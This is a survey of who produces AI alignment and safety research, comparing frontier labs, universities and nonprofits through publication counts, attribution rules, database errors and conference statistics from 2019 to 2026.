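# Where AI alignment research is done: inside and outside frontier AI developers

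## What is being counted, and who is inside

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment research is work on that task and on detecting when a system pursues something else. Researchers do it in four kinds of organisation: the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples), universities, nonprofits, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The companies' share of the research depends heavily on which work one counts and which group one assigns each researcher to.

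Where alignment research is done matters to anyone judging a claim that a model is safe, because the companies that build the models write part of the research behind such claims. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the companies best placed to see a risk in a deployed product have economic and reputational reasons to play it down. Outside researchers have less at stake, but they lack the user logs and incident reports they would need to check. The argument about companies is based on their incentives and on a shortage of company papers about deployed products, and that shortage could have more ordinary explanations. Some readers clearly want to know who wrote the research, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts an asterisk beside every "industry-affiliated" reference. Funders have a different reason to care. Delaney,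 Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that a funder who ignores what the companies will study anyway may duplicate their work.

### Alignment research and safety research

Most datasets count safety research, which is broader than alignment. It also includes robustness (whether a system works reliably on unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. Whoever builds the dataset decides how broad the category is.

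The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defines safety research broadly, as work on getting AI systems to do their job in practice while causing as little unintended harm as possible. This includes bias, explainability and much of human-computer interaction. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Silva and Oduro think this definition leaves out harms that should count, especially racial harm, but they use it because it matches the one in the companies' own safety frameworks.

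Three papers show how the boundary works. In the first, the 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train a language model to follow instructions. This is alignment research by any definition, but the training also made the product more useful, and Delaney and colleagues concede that no clear line separates safety work from capabilities work. The second paper won a prize at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. According to the conference's fact sheet for that year, it shows that simple attacks or even harmless further training can "jailbreak" a model, or get it past its restrictions. The paper has "safety alignment" in its title, but under a strict definition of alignment it could be classed as robustness research. The third, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, measured how error rates in commercial face analysis differ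 by skin colour and gender. It counts as safety research under ETO's rules but as ethics under Silva and Oduro's. An alignment count would therefore include one or two of these papers, a narrow safety count two, and a broad safety count all three.

The definition of safety also changes the count in large sets of papers. Silva and Oduro reclassified 1,882 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classified as safety, and placed 27.3% in safety, 31.0% in reliability and explanation, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, while Silva and Oduro confirm 2,182 from 2020 to 2025. The gap is partly due to different definitions and partly because ETO searches the whole English-language literature, while Silva and Oduro search ten conferences.

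A broader definition also tends to lower the labs' share. Strauss and colleagues find that in their sample only academic researchers still pay attention to ethics and bias, so including those subjects adds mostly university papers. A broader definition also changes which companies look important. In ETO's table of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024, the car-parts maker Robert Bosch has 93 and ranks ahead of Nvidia. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the table, so it is a poor starting point for finding out who studies deception in language models.

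### Who is inside

A frontier developer, or lab for short, is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Research is "inside" when a lab's employees do it and "outside" when anyone else does. Outside research is not necessarily independent, since it includes work by university groups that depend on a lab's grant. It also includes work by companies that are not frontier developers, such as Bosch.

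The word "lab" needs care because many writers use it for any research group. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from 35 "AI safety labs" and other individual authors. Its list includes Anthropic and Meta alongside METR (a nonprofit that tests models), the University of California's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Such a list is useful for finding safety papers, but not for dividing them by sector.

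Even which companies count as frontier developers is open to dispute. Delaney and colleagues include only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because these had carried out the largest publicly known training runs, drew many of the citations in AI research and seemed to have the best chatbots. They say Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google would meet some of those criteria. They made that judgement in 2024, and the list is likely to change.

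Google is the hardest developer to classify. It has owned DeepMind since 2014, but it also ran a separate AI group, Google Brain, until it merged that group into DeepMind in April 2023. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) counts DeepMind separately from Google because DeepMind had long operated with some independence. Delaney and colleagues exclude Google Brain up to the merger. Strauss and colleagues combine everything labelled "Google" with everything labelled "DeepMind" from 2020 to early 2025. So Strauss and colleagues would count a Google Brain safety paper from early 2022 as a lab paper, while Delaney and colleagues would leave it out.

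Microsoft is a difficult case because of its size. It has its own very large research arm and has partnered with OpenAI since 2019. Strauss and colleagues count it among their five companies. Excluding it would remove 369 of the 1,527 generative-AI papers in their corporate total, or 24%.

Some companies are too new to fit the old categories. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 research start-ups that raised a combined $23 billion within two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, from OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has reportedly raised $8 billion. Its only stated goal and product is a safe superintelligence, so it is unclear whether to count all of its work as safety research or none of it. It is also unclear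 whether it is a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the models a company has trained, and Safe Superintelligence keeps its models private. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, does sell a product that outsiders can examine, a platform for customising models.

Safety start-ups are also hard to classify. Conjecture, for example, is an alignment company that has worked on designs meant to keep a system's reasoning within what people can understand and control. It belongs to industry because it has investors and may have customers, but it is outside the frontier developers because it does not train frontier models. A table with only "industry" and "academia" columns cannot show both.

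### Papers, citations, results, researchers, money

"The labs' share" can be a share of at least five things. Papers are the easiest to count but the crudest measure, since a paper that makes a minor change to a known method counts as much as one that starts a new field. Citations correct for that a little, but they measure attention, and a paper from a famous company gets attention partly because the company is famous.

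Counting results comes closer to showing what most people want to know, which is who found the methods that work. Cottier and colleagues tried to do this for language models in general. They took technical innovations from a survey of the field, traced each to the paper that introduced it, and checked which ones the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted. OpenAI's innovations appeared about a third as often as Google's. The method works only for finished systems whose developers have described what went into them, and it depends on someone's list of what counts as an innovation. There is also less agreement about what has worked in alignment.

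A count of researchers measures effort, including work that is never published. The proper unit is the full-time equivalent, which is one person's full working time or part-time work that adds up to it. Counting authors is a poor substitute for counting staff, because one employee may sign ten papers and another none. Funding covers salaries, computing power and grants, and a company can pay for work that appears under a university's name. The share of alignment research attributed to frontier developers can therefore differ depending on the measure used.

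### Dividing one paper

Suppose eight people write a safety paper. Two work at an AI lab, five at a university and one at a nonprofit, and the first author is from the university. How much of the paper should count as the lab's work?

| Rule | Lab | University | Nonprofit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting: one full paper for every institution named | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting: shares in proportion to authors | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1 |
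| Lead attribution: the paper goes to whoever led it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Citations follow the same arithmetic. If the paper gathers 40, the lab gets 40, 10 or none.

Whole counting credits an organisation with every paper it had a hand in. ETO's tables use it, and so do Cottier and colleagues. It overstates the contribution of any organisation that plays a small role in many projects, and the shares can add up to well over 100%. Cottier and colleagues note that the choice of counting method hardly matters in their data, because only 3.6% of their publications involve more than one of the companies they compare. The choice could matter more when comparing companies with universities, which may write papers together far more often.

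Lead attribution has the opposite fault, because it gives no credit to a lab scientist who proposed and supervised the project but is listed as the last author. Delaney and colleagues use a variant that includes a paper if its first author names one of their three companies as an affiliation, or if the company published the research on its own website. If the lab in the example posted the paper on its website, its credit would rise from 0 to 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* marks a work with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. The example paper would get no asterisk, since only two of its eight authors are from the lab.

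Fractional counting, which Strauss and colleagues use, is a compromise that treats all authors as equal contributors, even on a paper with forty names, where they are not. It also requires a rule for people with two employers. Strauss and colleagues give each author a single affiliation, choosing one of their eleven tracked institutions whenever they can. If one of the five university authors also worked part-time at a tracked lab, and the university was not tracked, the lab's share would rise from 0.25 to 0.375.

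One can't guess in advance whether adjusting for shared authorship will raise or lower the companies' share. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the five companies have 383 of 1,178 safety papers (33%) before the adjustment and the equivalent of 255 of 693 (37%) after it. The universities lose more because a larger share of the authorship on their papers belongs to people elsewhere, and the adjusted total excludes anyone outside the eleven institutions.

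### How the datasets come about

Counting papers by institution also requires knowing where each author works. The usual source is OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers that assigns institutions to authors automatically, but it makes large errors for the labs. Cottier and colleagues found 81 works under OpenAlex's label for OpenAI but 236 whose raw affiliation text contained the company's name. The paper on GPT-3, one of OpenAI's best-known models, had no mention of OpenAI in its author data. OpenAlex did credit OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, a landmark in image recognition from 2012. One of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had since moved to OpenAI, but OpenAlex also applied the OpenAI label to his co-author Geoffrey Hinton. When Cottier and colleagues corrected the OpenAI records by hand, the company's citations per author per year fell from 163 to 96.

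Strauss and colleagues had the same problem. They found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, and the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from their data. To fill the gap, they collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including blog posts. This added work that OpenAlex would have missed, but it also counted blog posts and other website research for the two companies without doing the same for universities.

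The problem is wider than AI. The review *OpenAlex* (2025) cites a finding that more than 60% of the catalogue's records are missing some or all of their institutional information. The commercial database Scopus does better for individual institutions, according to *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026), though spot checks against the published articles found errors in both. The alternative is to read affiliations off the front page of each paper's PDF, which is quick and works for papers no catalogue has processed yet. But *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (2026) notes that some authors write only "Department of Computer Science" without naming the university.

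Sorting papers by topic also introduces errors. Strauss and colleagues first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "control", "testing" or "bias", which halved their collection, and then had a language model remove about two-thirds of the remainder. Keywords can match unrelated papers, since "alignment" can refer to lining up two medical images. Silva and Oduro therefore had a language model compare all 69,290 titles and abstracts with written definitions, then had a model recheck the 8,374 papers that seemed to concern safety or ethics.

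To test the labels, they ran a sample through a second model from another company. The two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether a paper belonged in the study, and in 85% on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper or a side note. On the second question, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46, though a statistic better suited to lopsided categories gave 0.79. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 96 of 131. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistake the two share is still in the data.

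The results of a classifier given only the abstract also depend on how authors present their work. Two groups can run much the same experiment, and the safety count will include only the one that mentions misuse in its abstract. The count omits work that never becomes a paper, which may be a good part of what the labs do.

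## Industry's share of machine learning research as a whole

Companies' share of all machine learning research provides a baseline for judging their share of alignment research. For example, if companies write a third of all machine learning papers, writing a third of alignment papers would make them no more prominent in alignment than in the field as a whole. In this section, "industry" means any company with a research team, from OpenAI to Bosch, so the figures are a baseline for companies in general and only a rough one for frontier developers.

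Companies now build nearly all of the most prominent models, yet their share of papers at the main conferences has fallen since about 2021.

### The rise up to 2020

The best-known account of the rise is *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They measured both the inputs and the outputs of AI research.

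| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmark records held by industry, alone or with universities | 62% of the time (before 2017) | 91% of the time (since 2020) |

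Industry's share of conference papers changed least, growing by 16 percentage points in twenty years, while its share of the largest models grew by 85 points in eleven. University groups that can't train large models can still write papers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson attribute much of the difference to computing power. In 2021 the average industry model for classifying images had 29 times as many parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) as the average academic one.

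They also doubted that the field would settle into the usual arrangement, with basic research at universities and applied work at companies. Their example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google Brain developed in 2017. It was both a basic advance and something companies could use almost at once. They thought policy-makers should aim to ensure that universities have enough capability to audit industry's models or build alternatives, rather than aim for any particular academic share of research.

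These figures end in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT, and should be read as history.

### Who builds the notable models

Industry's share of notable models has hardly changed since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, or 91.6%. Universities produced one alone and five with companies, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI made 19, Google (including DeepMind) 12 and Anthropic 7, so the three developers that Delaney and colleagues studied account for about 40% of the list.

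The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks more than 3,700 models and uses its own definition of "notable". According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of five criteria: it improved on the state of the art, was highly cited, had historical significance, had over a million monthly users, or cost more than $1 million to train. The last two favour companies, since few university groups have a million users or can spend a million dollars on one training run. Epoch also counts a model as a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a company model with a few academic authors is counted as industry. A looser rule would classify more models as collaborations but would probably not change the overall pattern.

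### Conference papers after the peak

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) between 2014 and 2024. It mainly examines whether researchers share code and data, but it also records whether each paper had at least one author from industry. A language model read the affiliations from the text of each paper, and it was right on 96% of the 160 papers that the researchers checked by hand.

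Industry's share of the empirical papers, which make up 92% of the total, peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably. Coakley and colleagues chart the yearly shares but do not list them, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The timing of the peak is consistent with the earlier study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which measured the rise and ended near the peak, with a figure of 38% for 2020.

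Two narrower studies put the turning point at about the same time. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the proportion of AAAI and IJCAI papers written jointly by universities and companies rose until 2020 or 2021 and then declined. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds that the share of natural language processing papers with an industry affiliation stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022.

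Industry's share of papers can fall even if companies publish more of them. The five conferences accepted 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of 82%. The number of industry papers would have fallen over those years only if industry's share had shrunk by more than 45%, for instance from 40% to below 22%. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number of industry papers has declined, but the chart they refer to shows percentages.

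### Preprints

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examines arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review, because conferences reject some papers and companies may never submit theirs. It covers all papers in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025 and uses a language model to classify them as academic, industry, mixed or unknown.

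The unknown papers are a serious problem because they made up 32% of the total in 2021 and 37% in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 from each year by hand and used the proportions they found to divide the rest. The table gives industry's share, calculated from their counts, with and without that correction.

| Year | Papers | With an industry author, among classified papers | With an industry author, after dividing up the unknowns |
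|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 38% | 36% |
| 2022 | 14,804 | 39% | 35% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 37% | 32% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 36% | 35% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 35% | 36% |

The classified papers show a slow decline that doesn't appear in the corrected figures, and a sample of 50 is too small to tell which is right. For 2025, sampling error alone could move the corrected figure by about five points either way, and the dip in 2023 may also be noise. It seems safe to say that industry was involved in roughly a third of AI preprints throughout the period, and that any decline was small.

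The number of papers with an industry author rose from about 4,500 to about 16,300 on the corrected counts, a factor of 3.7, while the number of purely academic papers grew by a factor of 3.5. Companies as a group were therefore not withdrawing from publication.

That third includes every paper with an industry author, counted in full, and about three-quarters of those papers in 2025 also had an academic author. If each joint paper counted as half a paper for industry, its share in 2025 would be 23%. Papers by companies alone made up only 9%. A figure for alignment research should be compared with whichever of these three uses the same counting rule.

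None of these figures can be compared directly with the 33% and 37% that Strauss and colleagues give for five companies, because the total in that study covers only eleven institutions. The general datasets also have no category for nonprofits. Coakley and colleagues divide papers into those with an industry author and those written only by academics, and Maganur and Kejriwal label ambiguous ".org" addresses unknown. This gap matters little for machine learning as a whole, but it makes the datasets a poor model for counting research in a field such as alignment, where nonprofits do part of the work.

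### What the collaboration index measures

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether universities and companies write papers together more or less often than expected. The raw share of joint papers is misleading because teams are growing. The average paper in their data had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025, and a larger team is more likely to include authors from both by chance. Their Normalized Collaboration Index is meant to correct for this.

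They first estimate what fraction of all authors work at universities, *a*, and what fraction at companies, *c*. Every author on a purely academic paper counts as academic and every author on a company paper as industry. Authors of joint papers are split equally between the two. Then they imagine filling each author list at random from this pool. For a paper with *k* authors, the chance of getting at least one person from each side is

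1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* − (1 − *c*)^*k* + (1 − *a* − *c*)^*k*

The second term is the chance that a paper has no academic author, and the third is the chance that it has no company author. A paper with neither would be subtracted twice, so the last term adds it back once.

The index is the actual share of joint papers, meaning those with both academic and company authors, divided by the share expected if teams formed at random. Suppose that 70% of authors are academics and 30% work at companies, which is close to what the counts imply. A random team of two would be joint 42% of the time, since the chance of two academics is 49% and of two company researchers 9%. A team of five would be joint 83% of the time and a team of ten 97%. The expected share is the average of this chance over all the papers posted in a month. If 20% of papers are joint and the expected share is 83%, the index is 0.24.

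A value of 1 would mean that researchers choose co-authors without regard to sector. The monthly values were mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 once the unknown papers were divided up, so joint papers appeared at roughly a quarter to a half of the rate that random mixing would produce. Maganur and Kejriwal set aside the December 2025 value of 0.006 because that month's data were incomplete. They found no significant trend in machine learning or computational linguistics, and a modest rise in human-computer interaction, which started from the lowest level.

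Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that collaboration is "suppressed" and that the boom in generative AI may be reinforcing "institutional silos". I don't think the index is enough to support these conclusions, since people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution.

Two departments of the same university would probably also score below 1 on this test, so the flat trend is more informative than the score itself. The two sectors came no closer to mixing freely, even as teams grew and the number of papers more than tripled.

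### Research on foundation models

If computing power determines who can do research, industry's share should be highest in work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own uses. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined foundation model papers at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 and assigned each to its senior author's institution.

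| Sector | Institutions | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 611 | 4,851 | 74.5% |
| Industry | 163 | 1,425 | 21.9% |
| Other (hospitals, independent researchers) | not given | 239 | 3.7% |

The total of 6,515 is larger than the 5,889 accepted papers they identified, probably because it includes rejected or withdrawn ICLR submissions. Crediting only the senior author also leaves out industry's part in papers that professors led. Even so, 22% is close to the 23% for arXiv when each joint paper counts as half, so industry does not seem to write an unusually large share of the papers in this expensive field.

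This is because most of these papers did not require building a foundation model. Only 13.3% concerned pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Nearly half studied models in use, and another 36.1% adapted or analysed models after pre-training. Among the minority of papers that disclosed how many graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) they used, the median was four. When Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, 46% reported using more processors than their papers stated. But frontier training runs use so many more than four that even substantial under-reporting would not change the conclusion.

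Industry's output is also concentrated in a few companies. Google and Microsoft published more of these papers than any other institution, ahead of Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford. But the average company published 8.7 papers, only slightly more than the average university's 7.9.

### Money and citations

Companies also influence papers that their employees do not write. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 11% of papers at top AI conferences had industry funding in 2020 and 9% did in 2022. The drop is small and covers only two years, and the study cautions that it does not necessarily mean a smaller industry presence. A company can cut its grants to universities while hiring more researchers.

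As the title indicates, papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations than others. This doesn't prove that the money improved the research, because companies may choose to fund groups that are already successful. The title also refers to "greater insularity", so some of the extra citations could come from within the funded group. Hao and colleagues find that institutions with more computing power also receive more citations, though they note that reputation and researchers' networks probably play a part. Company co-authors seem to help too, as *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) associates their presence on academic teams with greater success for both papers and code.

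### Why the shares moved apart

Industry's share of models and its share of papers can move in opposite directions. There were 95 notable models in 2025, while the five conferences accepted 12,026 papers in 2024. Companies can build nearly all of the models and still write a minority of the papers, especially when most papers study models that someone else trained. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. By releasing them, Meta gave universities models to study and may have helped to lower industry's share of papers.

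That explains how the two shares can differ, but not why the conference share began to fall when it did. One common explanation is that companies have become more secretive. In 2019, Gundersen observed in *Standing on the Feet of Giants* that industry's rise had not closed off AI research, since Google, Facebook and Microsoft were giving away the software that everyone used. The later conference study, which he co-authored, suggests that companies now hold back the work closest to their products. Consistent with this, Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Google DeepMind has also tightened its rules on what its researchers may publish.

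Coakley and colleagues also offer weaker evidence. They found that since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their methods more fully than academic papers, and they suggest that companies may now publish mainly what they are content to share. But the change began in 2018, when industry's share was at or near its peak, so the later fall in that share cannot have caused it. Over the whole period, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

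The arXiv counts are the main evidence against the secrecy explanation, because they show companies publishing far more in 2025 than in 2021. Frontier developers could still have become more secretive, since a single "industry" category would hide a sharp cutback by a handful of labs if hundreds of other companies published more. Companies may also have kept writing papers but sent fewer to conferences, which would explain why their share fell there and stayed roughly level on arXiv. The funding study also raises the possibility of a move away from the top conferences.

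Growth at universities must account for part of the fall, at least arithmetically, since the conferences nearly doubled in size in three years and industry did not keep pace. Universities may also be keeping more of their graduates. According to a third-party summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia rather than industry. The summary gives no percentage to compare with the earlier figure of almost 70%, so the size of the reversal is unclear.

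China's growth may have lowered industry's share, but nobody has properly tested this. Stanford HAI ranks China first in number of AI publications, and China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. If most of the additional Chinese papers came from universities, they would have pulled industry's share down everywhere. But China also has large corporate research groups, and Alibaba alone made 11 of the notable models of 2025. Coakley and colleagues leave a breakdown by region to future work, and without one, China's effect cannot be separated from that of universities elsewhere.

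## Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

A count published in 2026 partly separates safety papers from other machine learning papers, and nonprofits from universities, which the general datasets do not do. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The safety papers among them were searched for the names of labs, nonprofits and funders. Safety research grew very fast over the period, and most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to a safety organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together appear on at most about a tenth of the safety papers.

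### How the count works

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and general capabilities. The safety class is meant for work on frontier models and misalignment. Papers on hallucination or fairness belong in the neighbouring classes, though the compilers admit the boundary is fuzzy. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and rated, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

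The second pass used the full text, which the compilers could retrieve for about 2,300 of the 2,328 safety papers. They searched the first page and the acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They then used a language model to classify each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

The model also assigned each paper a lead organisation. A company counts as the lead only if its employees led the work, so one DeepMind author among university colleagues does not make the paper a DeepMind paper. A fellowship programme such as MATS, which places early-career researchers with mentors, can count as the lead even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements.

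### From nine papers to 999

| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew by a factor of 111 from 2019 to 2026. The conferences grew by a factor of 4.4, so safety's share of papers grew by a factor of 25. A few wrong labels in 2019 would change the growth in share a lot, because there were only nine safety papers that year. The share grew almost ninefold from 2022, when there were 48 safety papers, to 2026.

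The 2026 row covers only two conferences, but they accepted almost as many papers as all three did in 2025. Safety papers make up a similar share at all three, so adding NeurIPS should raise the number of papers much more than the percentage.

The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when accepted papers increased by 35% and safety papers by 266%. If safety had kept its 2023 share, there would have been about 136 safety papers in 2024 instead of 370. The timing fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, given the time needed for research and peer review. Silva and Oduro, who counted safety papers at ten conferences, also link the growth to chat models. In their data, the subfields that deal with attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025.

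Some of this growth may be relabelling. Silva and Oduro count attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. A university group that switched from image classifiers to language models could therefore have entered the safety count without changing its methods or motives. Neither project measured how many groups did this.

### Checking the growth against other counts

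Silva and Oduro's yearly figures are very close to those of the three-conference count.

| Period | Three conferences | Share | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| All six years | 1,320 | 3.2% | 2,182 | 3.1% |

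The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two projects share much of their data and methods. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS account for 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, and the two projects have identical totals of accepted papers for those conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both used DeepSeek's Flash models and the same four classes, and all 17 subfields in the three-conference count are among Silva and Oduro's 19. Similar models following similar instructions on many of the same abstracts ought to agree, and they could easily make the same mistakes.

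Silva and Oduro's own checks are better evidence. The second company's model classified 12.5% of all papers as concerning safety or ethics, compared with 12.1% for the original model. Their recheck removed 31% of the safety candidates but didn't change the shape of the growth. In the disagreements that one of them reviewed by hand, the original model's only sorting errors were keeping papers it should have dropped, so a count without such a recheck probably includes some papers that don't belong.

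The number of papers counted depends far more on the definition of safety than on the choice of model. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and had a language model confirm that each was about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

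Roytburg and Miller's 2,874 safety papers and Silva and Oduro's 2,182 are largely different papers, although the totals are fairly close. When Silva and Oduro reclassified safety papers from Roytburg and Miller's set, they kept only about a quarter in the safety class. Roytburg and Miller also count general robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety, and their list includes papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as work on cautious reinforcement learning. The disagreement was largest at the big machine learning conferences. At NeurIPS, only 37% of the papers Roytburg and Miller selected counted as either safety or ethics under Silva and Oduro's definitions, compared with 97% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

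The best-known earlier figures come from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, and that annual output grew by 315% over the period but safety was still only about 2% of AI research. The update for 2018 to 2023 estimated growth of 312% and a share of about 2%.

ETO's steady 2% share is compatible with the conference figures. Its very broad category includes fairness and explainability, which were established subjects before the recent growth in alignment work. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, while safety in the narrow sense was still at 1.5% in 2023. A category made up mostly of the older subjects would have changed little by then, and ETO's series ended just before the jump in safety papers.

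### How often the labs appear

Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with full text, 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. These add up to 232, or 10%, but the sum counts a paper more than once if it has authors from more than one of these labs. The number of separate papers could be as low as 107, or 4.7%, if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a DeepMind author.

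The search also missed some affiliations, around 10% by the compilers' estimate. It covered only organisations on the list and could overlook a credit that was not on the first page or near the start of the acknowledgements. Allowing for the missed affiliations would raise the upper figure to about 11%.

These percentages use whole counting, and the labs' share is much smaller under lead attribution. DeepMind leads 42 papers, fewer than half of those it appears on. Only MATS (48) and Mila (46), an academic AI institute in Montreal, lead more. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore lead at most 42 each, so the three labs together lead between 42 and 126 papers, or 1.8% to 5.5%.

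The ranking of lead organisations favours those that are not companies, because the classifier applied a looser rule to them. The compilers say that it credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not give DeepMind or Anthropic the same credit for papers their staff had co-authored. DeepMind's total would be well above 42 under the rule used for Mila. MATS also benefits, since an acknowledgement can be enough for it to be credited with a paper, and some of the mentors behind its papers work at labs.

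The 10% figure mostly reflects the last two years, because three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026. Only 215 appeared before 2024, so the labs could have written a third of those or hardly any without changing the overall figure much. The published totals combine all eight years and do not give the labs' share in any one year. In 2026, however, 150 of 954 papers had a tie to anything on the compilers' list. If all of those ties were to labs, the labs' share that year would be 16%, plus whatever the search missed, which gives a rough upper limit. The records for individual papers are public, so a yearly series for the three labs would be simple to compile and useful to add.

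It is also hard to say whether 10% is high or low. We would compare it with the three labs' share of all 55,794 papers, but the compilers searched for affiliations only in the safety papers. About a third of AI preprints have an industry affiliation, but that share covers hundreds of companies, so it is not a benchmark for three. The 10% therefore does not show that the labs neglect safety compared with their other research.

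The labs' share also depends on which literature is counted. ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 put Carnegie Mellon University first, with 646 safety articles. An American company is seventh with 363. Its name is missing from the table, but it is almost certainly Google. ETO's country shares imply a total of about 56,000 articles, so Google appears on roughly 0.6% of them, whereas DeepMind alone appears on 4.7% of the safety papers at the three conferences. A narrower definition of safety and a more selective set of venues both favour the labs, and we can't separate the two effects with these figures.

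Growth outside the United States also reduces American companies' share of the safety articles in ETO's data. Articles with American authors increased by 66% between 2019 and 2024, those with Chinese authors by 365%, and those with Indian authors by nearly 1,500% from a low base.

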